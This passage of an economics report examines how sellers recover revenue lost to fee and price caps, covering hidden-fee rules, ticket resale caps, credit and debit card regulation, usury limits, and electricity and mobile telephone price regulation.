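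In London, the largest measured increase in nightly rates came from hosts who had no cleaning fee to hide. Simple displacement, in which a host who can no longer hide a £60 fee lowers it and raises the nightly rate, does not explain this. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) reports something closer to displacement in a simulated car-rental market, where sellers recover part of their lost fee revenue through the daily rate. Guests who booked one of the London flats without a cleaning fee for three nights paid about £23 more as a result, while the relative cut in cleaning fees saved other guests less than £1. Since the study compares groups of hosts, it does not show how the display affected London prices overall. These figures also leave out the benefit to guests of being able to compare flats properly. In some cases the higher rates led to fewer bookings, according to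 UNLV, where one of the researchers teaches.

American hotels responded in different ways. Lighthouse's *What price transparency revealed about US resort fees*, a podcast from a company that sells hotel data, reports that most hotels still charge no resort fee. In some high-demand destinations, more hotels adopted one after the rules changed, and in others hotels adjusted the size of the fee. The new fees suggest that resort fees have uses besides hiding the charge. For example, a guest with a 20% discount on the room rate may still have to pay the resort fee in full.

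Ticket fees in New York have also persisted under a rule requiring all-in prices. Since 29 August 2022, ticket sellers there have had to disclose the total cost, including all fees, according to Venable's *Ticket Platforms, Beware* (2022). In 2016 the state's attorney general found that fees on tickets from the original seller averaged 21% of face value. NITO (2025), a trade group for independent talent agents and managers, put the average at 28.7%. The two figures come from separate surveys, and neither shows whether the rise came before or after 2022. NITO notes that the venue, the ticketing platform and the promoter share the fee. Because they do not have to divide it with the artist, they may prefer a high fee to a high face value even when buyers see only the total.

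Hosts can also charge only some guests. A host who includes a cleaning fee in the total could reduce it and instead bill guests who fail to strip the beds or take out the rubbish. This charge depends on what the guest does, so it is not obviously a mandatory fee. California passed a further law on disclosing cleaning tasks in September 2024, less than three months after SB 478 took effect (CalMatters, *AB 2202*, 2024).

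### Enforcement, and the separate rules for airlines

The FTC sent StubHub a public warning letter within days of the rule taking effect. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the agency alleged that StubHub was still misrepresenting ticket prices just as the release of the 2025 American football schedule was about to cause a surge in sales. In September 2025 the FTC sued Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster.

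The rule has survived a change of administration. Andrew Ferguson cast the only vote against it in December 2024. In April 2026, as FTC chairman, he told a Senate committee that the agency's policy would focus on combating hidden fees, LexBlog reports. A month earlier, Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, named fair and transparent ticketing as one of its three enforcement priorities. According to the Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer (2026), he described using the price rule alongside the BOTS Act, a law against software that gets around limits on ticket purchases, to pursue both brokers and large companies such as Ticketmaster.

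The rule doesn't cover long-term rentals, but the FTC has used its general powers to bring cases against landlords. *Price Transparency* (Ovadia 2026), an overview by an FTC economist, lists cases against Invitation Homes and Greystar, two of the country's largest rental companies. Early in 2026 the agency began considering a separate rule on rental housing fees. A mandatory monthly fee that a landlord leaves out of the advertised rent works like a resort fee, except that the tenant pays it throughout the lease.

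The Department of Transportation regulates airfare advertising, and its rule is stricter than the FTC's in one respect, because since 2012 it has required advertised fares to include taxes as well as the airline's own mandatory charges. Advertised fares can still exclude fees for checked bags and seat selection, because a passenger can travel without them. These fees are closer to the parking charge in the Gabaix and Laibson example than to a ticket site's service fee, since an experienced traveller can pack light and get a low fare that other people's baggage fees help to pay for.

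American policy on airline prices has recently moved in the opposite direction from the FTC's rule. A court has put newer airline fee rules on hold and the Trump administration has not tried to defend them, according to Consumers' Checkbook. A federal proposal in 2026 would loosen the rules on displaying fares. The StubHub results suggest that travellers would buy more flights, and more expensive ones, if airlines could again add mandatory charges late in the booking.

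### Caps on ticket resale

Governments have also begun to cap ticket resale prices, mainly to stop brokers from buying tickets in bulk and selling them at a profit. Such a cap limits what the reseller can charge for the ticket, but it may not cover the service fee that the resale platform adds.

Suppose a ticket has a face value of $100, and enough fans to fill every seat would pay $200 a seat, including fees. The platform normally adds a 15% fee. The table shows how the money is divided under different rules. Amounts are rounded to the nearest dollar except where the cents matter.

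| Rule | Reseller's price | Platform's fee | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $174 | $26 | $200 |
| Resale price at most $110, fee stays at 15% | $110 | $16.50 | $126.50 |
| Resale price at most $110, fee free to rise | $110 | up to $90 | up to $200 |
| Fee at most 10%, resale price free | $182 | $18 | $200 |
| Resale price at most $100, fee at most 10% | $100 | $10 | $110 |

If the platform leaves its fee at 15%, the cap on the resale price saves the buyer $73.50. If the platform can raise its fee freely, the buyer may save nothing. In that case, the reseller and the platform together have a recovery share of 100%, although the platform now gets most of the money. Resellers would try to get some of it back by listing with whichever platform offered them a rebate. Platforms could also compete for buyers by keeping fees low, so the full $90 is an upper limit.

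Capping only the fee does not help the buyer. The number of seats is fixed and fans will still pay $200 in total, so the reseller raises the ticket price by as much as the platform's fee falls.

Governments differ in whether they limit resale prices, platform fees or both. Rhode Island bans resale above face value and also caps platform fees, according to *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Maine caps service fees at 10%. Vermont passed a law in May 2026 that limits resale prices to 10% above face value, and the council of Washington, DC, approved the same limit in July. Under that limit, a buyer pays at most $110 for a $100 ticket if the limit includes the service fee. If it doesn't, the buyer could pay $110 plus whatever the platform charges. Massachusetts is considering a similar cap, which its governor announced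 as a way to cut both resale prices and fees.

Ontario recently banned reselling tickets above face value, which France, Italy, Ireland and Japan already prohibit. A British bill would limit resale platforms' fees as well as the resale price.

Shearer proposes the combination in the last row of the table for the whole United States. Resale above face value would be illegal, and platforms could charge no more than 10% for processing. He would make the platform liable as well as the broker, which should make the ban harder to evade because a handful of large websites is much easier to check than thousands of resellers.

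He estimates that Americans pay $13.6 billion a year in processing fees and considers half of that excessive. Resale above face value costs them another $4.9 billion, while tickets that brokers sell at a loss save them about $0.4 billion. The excess fees and the net cost of resale add up to the $11 billion in his title.

The $6.8 billion of excess fees is the less certain part of that total, because it would be a saving only if face values stayed the same. Venues and promoters receive part of the fees on original sales, and a 10% cap would reduce that income. For a popular show, they could press for a higher face value and recover much of the loss, as the reseller does in the fourth row of the table. Raising the face value would also raise the legal maximum for resale. A promoter who wants cheap seats, perhaps because a singer insists on them, would not do this. For other events, the cap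 might mainly change how venues, promoters, platforms and artists divide the same amount of money.

In *State Regulation of the Resale Ticket Market*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Diana Moss (2026) objects to resale caps partly because they would regulate the competitive part of the market and leave the monopolised part, original sales, uncontrolled. Ticketmaster handles about 80% of original online sales for major concert venues, by the FTC's count, and also runs a resale site. A resale cap that drove competing resale sites out of business could strengthen Ticketmaster. This objection is weaker against Shearer's plan, which also limits platform fees, than against the Vermont law.

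Shearer also rejects the usual argument that resale at market prices gets tickets to the people who value them most. He replies that it may only get them to richer fans, and that the higher price does not increase supply because the extra money goes to a broker rather than the artist or venue. Brokers who leave the market do not reduce the number of seats, unlike landlords under rent control, who take flats off the rental market when they sell. A fan who falls ill can still get her money back by reselling at face value.

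Under a strict cap, the $110 tickets still go to buyers who are lucky, fast or have a friend at the venue. Some holders will sell privately for $200 in cash, outside any platform. Critics of resale caps worry that they will push buyers towards Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace, where counterfeits are harder to police. Shearer thinks this danger is overblown, because ticket fraud is a fairly small problem, digital tickets have become more secure and banks can refund buyers. But a buyer who pays $200 in cash for a genuine ticket has no fraud to report, and a ban that relies on platforms will not reach the seller.

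## Limits on card fees and interest rates: how much of the lost revenue came back

Consumer credit is one of the best places to measure how much lost revenue sellers recover under a price cap, because banks record every charge on every card account. Private cash sales of tickets, for example, leave no such record. Estimates for card issuers range from about zero to 42% of the lost revenue, and a car dealer who also lends can in principle recover all of it.

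### Penalty fees under the CARD Act

American card issuers used to earn a lot from penalty fees. Between April 2008 and January 2010, customers with credit scores below 620 paid 23.3% of their average balance a year in fees of all kinds, more than the 20.6% they paid in interest. Congress limited penalty fees in the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009. From February 2010, an issuer could charge a customer for going over her credit limit only if she had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of her previous six payments had also been late.

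Critics expected issuers to raise interest rates instead. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues tested this in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. The two are similar in that most banks run them from the same division, and the owner of a small business personally guarantees the debt. Their fees and interest had also moved in parallel before the Act.

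For customers with credit scores below 660, fees fell by 5.3% of balances a year relative to those on business cards, or about $58 per account. Over-limit fees made up 3.3 percentage points of the fall and late fees 1.5. Customers with higher scores had paid much lower fees, which fell by only 0.5% of balances. The average saving across all accounts was 1.6% of balances, which Agarwal and colleagues extrapolate to $11.9 billion a year nationwide.

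Issuers recovered a little of the lost revenue from late fees themselves. In August 2010 they cut the usual fee from $40 to $25 and seem to have ignored all customers' earlier late payments. By November they were charging $35 more often than $25, because many customers had paid late again.

Card issuers do not seem to have recovered any of the lost revenue through interest. Interest charges on consumer cards fell very slightly relative to those on business cards, so the best estimate of the share recovered is just below zero. The margin of error is wide, though, and the data rule out a share above 61% but not one of 40%. The comparison would also miss any increase that issuers applied to consumer and business cards alike.

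The Act made it harder to raise rates on existing customers, so Agarwal and colleagues looked separately at new accounts, where issuers could set rates more freely. Interest charges on these accounts rose by about 0.2 points, far less than the 5.3 points needed to replace the fees. The study also found no clear evidence that issuers cut lending. Balances hardly changed, and credit limits rose by about $114 from an average of $2,808, with a margin of error of roughly $600. The study found no change in the number of new accounts, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

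The Act also required card statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of accounts paying about that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points from 5.3%, which saved borrowers at most $57 million a year in interest. The limits on fees saved them about 200 times as much.

### Why the fees did not come back as interest

In the earlier worked example, a fee that buyers saw in full completely undid a price cap. Penalty fees are different because many people who choose a card do not expect to pay late. Suppose a seller pays 20 per unit and sells 100 − *p* units at an advertised price of *p*. It also collects a fee of 20, until a regulator bans the fee.

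| Case | Advertised price | Fee | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers ignore the fee, before the ban | 50 | 20 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Buyers ignore the fee, after the ban | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Buyers see the fee, before the ban | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Buyers see the fee, after the ban | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1,600 |

When buyers ignore the fee, each extra customer brings in 20 on top of the price, so the seller keeps the price low to attract more of them. The ban removes that reason, so the seller raises the price by 10, half the fee, and loses a fifth of its customers. If it had kept the price at 50, the ban would have cut its profit by 1,000, to 1,500. Raising the price recovers only 100 of that loss.

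If buyers see the fee, the seller can move all 20 of it into the price without losing any customers. Sellers also replace the whole fee when competition is strong. If rivals have already pushed the total of price and fee down to the cost of 20, a seller who loses the fee has to raise its price by 20 or go out of business.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that competition between card issuers was weak and that customers partly overlooked the fees. They think it unlikely that issuers held rates down for fear of further regulation, because the industry's main lobby group was arguing at the time that the Act had raised interest charges.

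Other research mostly supports Agarwal and colleagues' findings. Jambulapati and Stavins (2013) found no sign that banks raised rates or closed accounts in anticipation of the CARD Act, though Agarwal and colleagues saw a small burst of rate increases in the two months before it took effect. According to Mukharlyamov and Sarin's *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (2019), a later study by Scott Nelson (2019) also finds that the Act made consumers better off overall. The long-run effects are less certain because Agarwal and colleagues' data end in 2011, too early to show whether lower profits led issuers to invest less or leave the market.

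The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer credit, later tried to lower the standard late fee to $8, which would have saved cardholders an estimated $10.5 billion a year. Banks sued, and the agency's new leadership dropped the rule in April 2025.

### Debit cards and the end of free accounts

When someone pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the customer's bank and passes the cost on to the shop. The Durbin Amendment, a 2010 law, required the Federal Reserve to limit this fee for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Since October 2011 the limit has been 21 cents per purchase, plus 0.05% of the purchase price and one cent for fraud prevention. The fee on an average purchase of $38 fell from 43 cents to 24 cents.

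Interchange fees helped pay for free bank accounts. Suppose a customer makes 20 such purchases a month and her account costs the bank $6 a month to run. Before the limit, her purchases brought in $8.60 a month in fees, and the bank made $2.60. Under the limit, they bring in $4.80, and the bank loses $1.20 unless it charges her something.

Mukharlyamov and Sarin compared banks above the $10 billion threshold with smaller ones. They estimate that the limit on card fees cut the share of basic current accounts that were free from 61% to 28% and raised the average monthly fee from $3.07 to $5.92. Banks usually waive the fee for customers who keep a minimum balance, but they raised that minimum by 21%, so poorer customers paid most of the new charges.

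The banks lost $5.5 billion a year in interchange fees and recovered $2.3 billion, or 42%, from account holders. This is a waterbed effect, in which a forced cut in one of a firm's prices causes another to rise.

Mukharlyamov and Sarin studied petrol, a standard product that stations price locally, and found that stations passed on at most 28% of their savings from Durbin. The rule's supporters had hoped that shops would pass their savings on to consumers. If all shops passed on 28%, consumers would receive about $1.5 billion a year. Overall, shops would then gain $4.0 billion a year, banks would lose $3.2 billion, and consumers would lose $0.8 billion. The consumer figure is shaky because it rests on six months of petrol prices. Other shops may have passed on more, or petrol stations may have done so later. But consumers may also have lost more than $0.8 billion, since 28% is an upper limit.

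Estimates of how much of the lost revenue banks recovered vary. Agarwal and colleagues report that an early draft by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation*, put the share at about 30%. Mukharlyamov and Sarin think a 2018 study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech overstates the share, because customers were moving deposits to large banks at the time. Those deposits would have increased the banks' fee income even if they had not raised any fees.

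Manuszak and Wozniak, in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets*, point out that small banks, which the limit did not cover, also changed their account prices after their large competitors did. A study that uses small banks as the comparison group therefore errs in the other direction and underestimates how much the limit raised fees. The small banks had lost no interchange revenue, so their higher fees brought in additional income rather than replacing lost income.

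Banks also had an incentive to move customers to credit cards, whose higher interchange fees the limit did not cover. *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025) describes banks making their credit cards more attractive for this reason. *Price regulation in two-sided markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2025), the published version of the debit card study, concludes that faster adoption of credit cards probably reduced shops' savings and may have wiped them out. The 42% counts only account fees, so banks probably recovered a larger share in total.

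Some shops were worse off from the start because card networks, which had previously charged less for small purchases, charged the maximum on every purchase after the limit took effect. On a $5 sale, that is about 22 cents, or 4.5%. Many Pricewatch retailers had likewise charged the maximum allowed for shipping.

### Usury limits and the price of a car

A usury limit is a legal maximum on an interest rate. Every American state had one at the country's founding. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could lend anywhere at the rates allowed in its home state. Many large card issuers then moved to states with permissive laws, such as Delaware and South Dakota, and lent from there to the whole country. The usury limits in their customers' states no longer restrained them.

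Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, still have a federal ceiling on card rates. It has been 18% since 1987, and several credit unions run healthy card businesses under it, according to *Capping Credit Card Rates* (Shearer, 2025).

A lender that also sells something can evade a usury limit without moving. Suppose a buyer with a poor credit record wants a $10,000 car and will repay the loan in one payment after a year. Because she might default, lenders want 30%, or $13,000 in total, but the law allows only 20%. A bank could collect no more than $12,000, so it refuses. A dealer who lends his own money can recover all of the lost interest without breaking the limit by pricing the car at $10,833 and charging 20% on that, which also comes to about $13,000.

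In a 2017 study of American car loans, Brian Melzer and Aaron Schroeder found that where usury limits were binding, dealers financed more of their customers' purchases and charged for the risk through the price of the car. The limits had little effect on who could get a loan.

The buyer in the example pays the same total as she would without the limit only if she keeps the loan for the full year. If she repays early, she saves some interest but still owes the extra $833 on the car, so the dealer's method makes early repayment more expensive than it would be without the limit.

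### Caps that count every fee

A total-cost cap prevents some of this displacement by limiting interest and fees together. The US Military Lending Act caps interest, most fees and credit insurance at a combined 36% a year on most loans to active-duty service members and their dependants. Suppose a service member borrows $1,000 for a year. If the cap covered only interest, the lender could charge $360 plus a $200 application fee. Under the Act, the interest and fee together can't exceed $360. But the Act exempts loans to buy a car that are secured by that car, so a dealer can still put the cost of credit into the car's price.

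The Act also affects civilians. Shearer writes that card issuers avoid charging anyone more than 36%, partly because they would otherwise have to check whether each customer was on active duty.

Since January 2015, Britain has capped charges on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans meant to last until the borrower's next wages. A lender may charge at most 0.8% of the loan per day in interest and fees, plus up to £15 if the borrower defaults, and total charges can't exceed the amount borrowed. A £200 loan repaid on time after 30 days can cost at most £48, and a borrower who falls months behind will never owe more than £400 in total. Without the limit on total charges, a lender could make up for a low daily rate by encouraging borrowers to take longer to repay.

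The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, reviewed the payday loan cap in 2017. It estimated that 760,000 borrowers were saving £150 million a year, or about £200 each, and found no evidence that people turned down by payday lenders were going to illegal lenders. The regulator had also tightened its other rules on payday lending in 2014, so the cap may not have caused all of the savings.

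Even a total-cost cap does not control how long loans last or who gets them. If a £100 loan costs £15 to process, a lender under the British cap loses money on a ten-day loan, for which it can charge at most £8, but can make money on a thirty-day loan, for which it can charge up to £24. In the United States, a two-week $300 loan at 36% a year earns about $4. Few lenders can cover their costs with that, so most will refuse to make such loans.

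*The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examines the 36% caps that Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota adopted for payday, instalment and car-title lenders. It compares the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores in these states with similar borrowers in states without caps. Five quarters after the caps took effect, the balances of those in the capped states had fallen by about $2,000 relative to the comparison group. The share who were seriously behind on their debts did not fall.

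These results suggest that the caps reduced lending to risky borrowers without making them more likely to repay on time. It is unclear whether borrowers were worse off, because the post does not report how much interest they saved or how they managed without the loans. The $2,000 fall is much larger than a typical payday loan, so most of it must have come from bigger loans.

Lenders may have moved some of their lending to safer customers. In *Interest Rate Caps Shift Credit Access, the Fed Finds*, Nawrocki (2026) writes that the New York Fed's work on state caps found that credit "wasn't so much reduced as it was reallocated". Lenders recover part of their lost revenue this way, but the people who could no longer borrow gain nothing.

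### The proposed 10% cap on credit card interest

In January 2026 President Trump called for a one-year cap of 10% on credit card interest. He could not impose it without Congress, and reportedly no major issuer had cut its rates to comply, according to EPI's *President Trump calls on Congress to pass a 10% cap* (2026). Republicans in Congress did little to help pass it. On 21 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trump said he would work with them on a cap, Newsday's *Trump vows to work with Democrats to cap credit card interest rates* (2026) reports. Elizabeth Warren, the likely next chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supports a cap.

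Cardholders who are charged interest pay an average rate of 22.36%, so a 10% cap would save a household that owes $8,000 about $1,000 a year. The economist Mariano Torras, interviewed in *Credit card cap* (Higham, 2026), expects lenders to respond with annual fees, smaller rewards, lower credit limits and fewer loans to risky customers, "probably all of these". The American Bankers Association also predicts that banks would close accounts, and warns that customers would turn to more expensive lenders.

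Shearer, who also proposed the national cap on ticket fees, makes the most detailed case for a cap on card rates. He took data on banks' costs and revenue for customers in each credit score band, replaced the actual interest rate with the capped one and checked whether banks would still make money.

| Cap | Interest saved per year | Cut in rewards | Cut in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $16 billion | None | None |
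| 15% | $48 billion | None | None |
| 10% | $100 billion | $27 billion | For scores below 600 |

Shearer's figures imply that banks would recover 27% of the revenue lost under a 10% cap, all of it by cutting rewards. He expects them to absorb the rest because they earn most of their card revenue from sources other than interest, mainly interchange fees, and because they could spend less on advertising. He warns that under a milder cap of 18%, banks might treat the cap as a target and charge their safest customers $7 billion a year more.

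ICLE's *The Illusion of Cheap Credit* objects that Shearer tests whether lending could stay profitable under a cap, but not how banks and borrowers would change their behaviour. This is a fair criticism, since a bank that could survive on a thinner margin will still look for ways to restore it. Credit Slips' *Why a 10% Credit Card Rate Cap Is a Terrible Idea* (2026) expects the knock-on effects to cancel much or even all of the savings, which would mean that banks recover close to 100% of the lost revenue. In a reply to the banking lobby, Shearer (2025) accuses his critics of using "generic Econ 101 principles" where they do not apply.

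The older card data support the prediction that the riskiest customers would lose access to credit. Before the CARD Act, issuers made a profit of 7.9% of balances on customers with scores below 620. If the interest rate had been 10% instead of 20.6%, they would have lost 2.7% of balances, even with the penalty fees that the Act later restricted. Defaults were unusually high in those recession years, so the loss would be smaller in normal times.

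### Why the recovery shares differ

A firm can recover lost revenue most easily if it also sells something the limit does not cover. When loan rates are capped, a car dealer can raise the price of the car, while a bank that only makes the loan has to accept the lower rate or refuse to lend. Card issuers earned interest as well as penalty fees, but they recovered little or nothing from interest after the CARD Act limited those fees. Customers had overlooked the fees when they chose a card, but they would have noticed a higher interest rate.

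Customers could also see the monthly fees on bank accounts, but banks still raised them. All the large banks had lost the revenue that paid for free accounts, so each could charge more with less fear that the others would undercut it. When the smaller banks also raised their prices, customers had even less reason to switch.

Under the proposed 10% cap on interest, card issuers would probably recover a share of their lost revenue closer to the 42% under Durbin than to the near-zero share under the CARD Act. The CARD Act limited fees that customers overlooked, while the cap would limit a price they can see and leave annual fees and rewards unrestricted. Every issuer would also lose revenue at once, as the large banks did under Durbin, and the amounts would be far larger. Borrowers could still keep most of the lost revenue, but cardholders who pay in full each month would cover part of it through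 smaller rewards or higher annual fees without saving any interest.

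## Electricity and telephone price caps, with and without service standards

An electricity distributor, the company that owns the local power lines, seldom has a competitor. Between 1994 and 2014, investor-owned American utilities spent an average of $727 a year per customer on transmission, distribution and administration, according to figures in Brown and Sappington (2023), *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*. Customers would have to pay much of that twice to support a rival network. Governments therefore usually let one company run the lines, and they regulate what it charges.

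The traditional method, cost-of-service regulation, sets prices that cover the company's costs plus a return on its investment. It gives companies a reason to inflate their costs, as *Section II. Incentive regulation* (2013), part of an online reference work for regulators, points out. Price-cap regulation instead fixes a path for prices several years ahead:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

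X is the yearly productivity gain the regulator expects. If inflation is 3% and X is 2%, a charge of $700 can rise to $707. The company keeps any further savings until the regulator resets the cap, which in British electricity distribution has typically happened every five years, according to lecture notes by the economist Paul Schrimpf.

Suppose a distributor saves $10 per customer per year from the start of a five-year price-cap period. It keeps $50 per customer before the reset, whether the saving comes from better software or from trimming fewer trees beside the power lines. The untrimmed trees may not bring down a line for years, perhaps not until after the reset.

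Unlike the buyers in the worked example, households can't easily leave when quality falls, and the company loses little revenue while their power is off. If customers paid the $727 evenly by the hour, an hour's outage would cost the company about 8 cents per customer.

### Longer outages

Researchers and regulators mostly measure reliability with two averages. SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the number of minutes without power per customer per year. SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions per customer. If one fault cuts off 200 of a company's 1,000 customers for 90 minutes and another cuts off all 1,000 for 6 minutes, the company's SAIDI is 24 minutes and its SAIFI is 1.2.

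Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010), in *Incentive regulation, service quality, and standards in U.S. electricity distribution*, found that outages lasted longer at U.S. electricity distributors under incentive regulation, which includes price caps, but that explicit quality standards offset this effect.

Malla's student paper, *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, covers 62 investor-owned utilities in 19 states from 1998 to 2011. Customers of utilities with standards backed by penalties or rewards lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year, compared with 144 minutes for customers of other utilities. Most of that gap disappears once Malla adjusts for things like customer density and the share of lines underground. After these adjustments, the standards reduced outage duration by slightly less than 4% and had no statistically clear effect on how often outages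 occurred. Utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which suggests that the standards worked partly by making companies spend money they would otherwise have saved.

Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, report a much larger improvement among 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean. Between 2003 and 2019, the duration of outages fell by an average of 40% and their frequency by 45% after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality. Networks that start with many outages may still have cheap repairs to make, which could explain part of the difference from Malla's 4%.

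*Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reports that reliability in Ontario declined after ten years of incentive regulation. Evidence from a single place is harder to interpret, because ageing equipment or worse weather could also have caused a decline.

### Faster telephone installation, slower repairs

American telephone companies moved to price caps and similar rules earlier. Sappington (2003), in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality*, reviewed the studies and found that some aspects of service seemed to improve relative to traditional regulation while others got worse.

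*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) found the same mix of better and worse service in data from 1991 to 2002. Under incentive regulation, companies installed new lines faster, received fewer fault reports and had more satisfied customers. But they met fewer of their installation commitments and took longer to fix the faults that customers reported.

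The companies' finances may explain some of this pattern. A company starts earning money from a new line once it works, and each fault it prevents saves a repair visit. Fixing a fault two days sooner costs more in staff and brings in almost nothing from a customer who can't switch to another company. A price cap can therefore improve the parts of service that earn or save the company money, and a regulator who looks only at the number of faults could miss the slower repairs.

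### Charging companies for lost minutes

Most American states now use some form of incentive regulation for electricity distribution. Regulators there and elsewhere often combine a price cap with service standards. According to a report that Malla cites, by 2007 twenty states had plans that could penalise utilities for missing a standard, though far fewer rewarded them for beating one.

Ideally, the penalty for each lost minute equals what customers would pay to avoid it. Suppose a distributor has a million customers who would each pay 10 cents to avoid losing a minute of power. The regulator sets a target of 100 lost minutes per customer a year and charges the company $100,000 for each minute above it. The company could save $1 million a year by trimming fewer trees, but this would add 15 minutes to its average and cost it $1.5 million in penalties, so it doesn't cut back.

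If the trimming cost $2 million, the company would stop trimming and pay the penalty. That would be the right decision if the regulator had valued the minutes correctly. A fixed quality floor, like the one in the worked example, would force the company to keep trimming unless the cost drove it out of the market. However, Brown and Sappington note that regulators seldom know exactly how much customers value better service, and that monitoring every part of a company's performance can be costly.

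Italy's regulations for 2016 to 2023 rewarded and penalized electricity distributors based on the frequency and duration of outages, according to *Lessons learned from Milan electric power distribution networks data analysis* (2022).

Averages like these treat one very long outage the same as many short ones. If 500 of the distributor's million customers lose power for 24 hours, SAIDI rises by only 0.72 minutes, and the penalty is $72,000. The company would pay the same if 720,000 customers lost power for one minute, which few of them would mind. Some regulators therefore require payments to individual customers whose service falls below a guaranteed standard, such as when their power stays off too long. *Approaches to setting electric distribution*, by the AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity market rules, covers both guaranteed standards and incentive rates for interruptions and lost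 minutes.

### The days that don't count

Reliability targets usually leave out the worst days. Under a widely used engineering standard, IEEE 1366, a day is a "major event day" if its SAIDI exceeds

exp(α + 2.5β)

where α is the average of the logarithm of daily SAIDI and β is its standard deviation. Suppose a typical day costs 0.2 minutes per customer, so that α is the logarithm of 0.2, and β is 1.2. The threshold is then about 4 minutes. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, slightly more than two days a year will exceed it. A storm that leaves a tenth of customers without power for two days costs an average of 288 minutes per customer, almost three times the yearly target in the earlier example, but none of those minutes count towards the company's normal performance.

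This exclusion makes sense because a single storm could otherwise outweigh a year of careful maintenance, and companies would earn rewards or pay penalties largely according to the weather. Italy's scheme also leaves out force majeure, meaning events beyond the company's control, and *Lessons learned from Milan electric power distribution networks data analysis* argues that including them would misrepresent the network's reliability. Yet the same paper finds that heat waves and exceptional rainfall have the greatest impact on Milan's network. How a company prepares for such weather affects how long its customers go without power, but the scheme gives it little reason to prepare if the regulator accepts the event as force majeure.

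The exclusion can also affect how companies plan. *Asset-Normalized Distribution Reliability Budget Optimization Using Historical Outage Benefits and Work-Type Learning* (2026) presents a method for dividing a reliability budget between projects. It concentrates on ordinary days and minor storms because capital spending on the network affects those most directly. A company that planned its whole budget this way would place little value on projects that help mainly in severe storms.

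The targets usually exclude very short outages too. Most American utilities count an interruption only if it lasts at least five minutes, so their records may show no interruptions for a factory that had to restart its machines after each of ten four-minute cuts.

Malla's study also uses only data that exclude major weather events and interruptions under five minutes, so it can't show whether utilities improved their ordinary performance by doing less to prepare for storms.

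### The waterbed effect in mobile telephony

The rise in account fees after the limit on debit card fees was an example of the waterbed effect. The late Paul Geroski, chairman of Britain's Competition Commission, coined the term during an investigation of mobile phone charges.

When someone on a landline calls a mobile, the landline company pays the mobile operator a termination rate for completing the call. The person receiving the call chose the operator, but the caller pays, so the operator can charge a high rate without losing subscribers. This income makes each subscriber more valuable, so operators compete for them with cheap deals. If a regulator cuts the termination rate, subscribers become less valuable and the deals get worse.

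Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, model this with several identical operators. Let *a* be each operator's share of all potential customers and *a₀* the share who have no mobile phone. When operators lose €1 of termination income per subscriber, the subscriber's bill rises by

(1 − a)² / [(1 − a)² + a × a₀]

With three operators that each serve 30% of potential customers, the bill rises by 94 cents. With a monopolist that serves 60%, it rises by only 40 cents, because many people would give up their phones if the price rose further. If everyone has a phone and operators compete, the bill rises by the full €1, which economists call a complete waterbed effect.

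Genakos and Valletti tested the prediction with data from more than twenty countries. They took the cheapest deals that each country's two largest operators offered to light, medium and heavy users. They then compared price changes in countries that began regulating termination rates with price changes elsewhere. The regulators did not control retail prices directly, so any effect on bills should have come through the termination rate.

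Regulation cut termination rates by about 10% and raised mobile bills by about 5%, or €25 a year per subscriber. Mobile prices were falling, so bills in regulated countries rose only relative to what subscribers would otherwise have paid. The size of the increase in bills is uncertain, with estimates from 2% to 15%. A simple comparison based on when regulation began gives about 13%, while a measure that also reflects how severely regulators treated each operator gives just under 5%.

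The operators' profits seem to have fallen after regulation, which suggests that they did not recover all of what they lost. But the profit data are noisy, and the 5% rise in bills does not measure what share they recovered.

Vodafone, Europe's largest mobile operator, helped fund the research and later cited it to the European Commission in opposing further cuts. It argued that the cuts would reduce the number of mobile users in the EU by almost 40 million.

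Regulators kept cutting mobile termination rates. France capped the rate for its two largest operators at 14.94 cents a minute in 2004 and had reduced it to 2 cents by 2011. Genakos and Valletti (2015), in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation*, repeated their analysis for 27 countries from 2002 to 2011, using a revised measure of how tough regulation was. They found that a 10% cut in termination rates had raised bills by about 7.6% in the early years, but the estimate for the whole decade was only 0.8%, too small to distinguish from zero.

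The waterbed effect persisted in the countries that introduced regulation between 2003 and 2005, including France and Germany. In this group, a 10% cut raised bills by about 3.2% over the decade. The countries that started in 2006 showed no waterbed effect.

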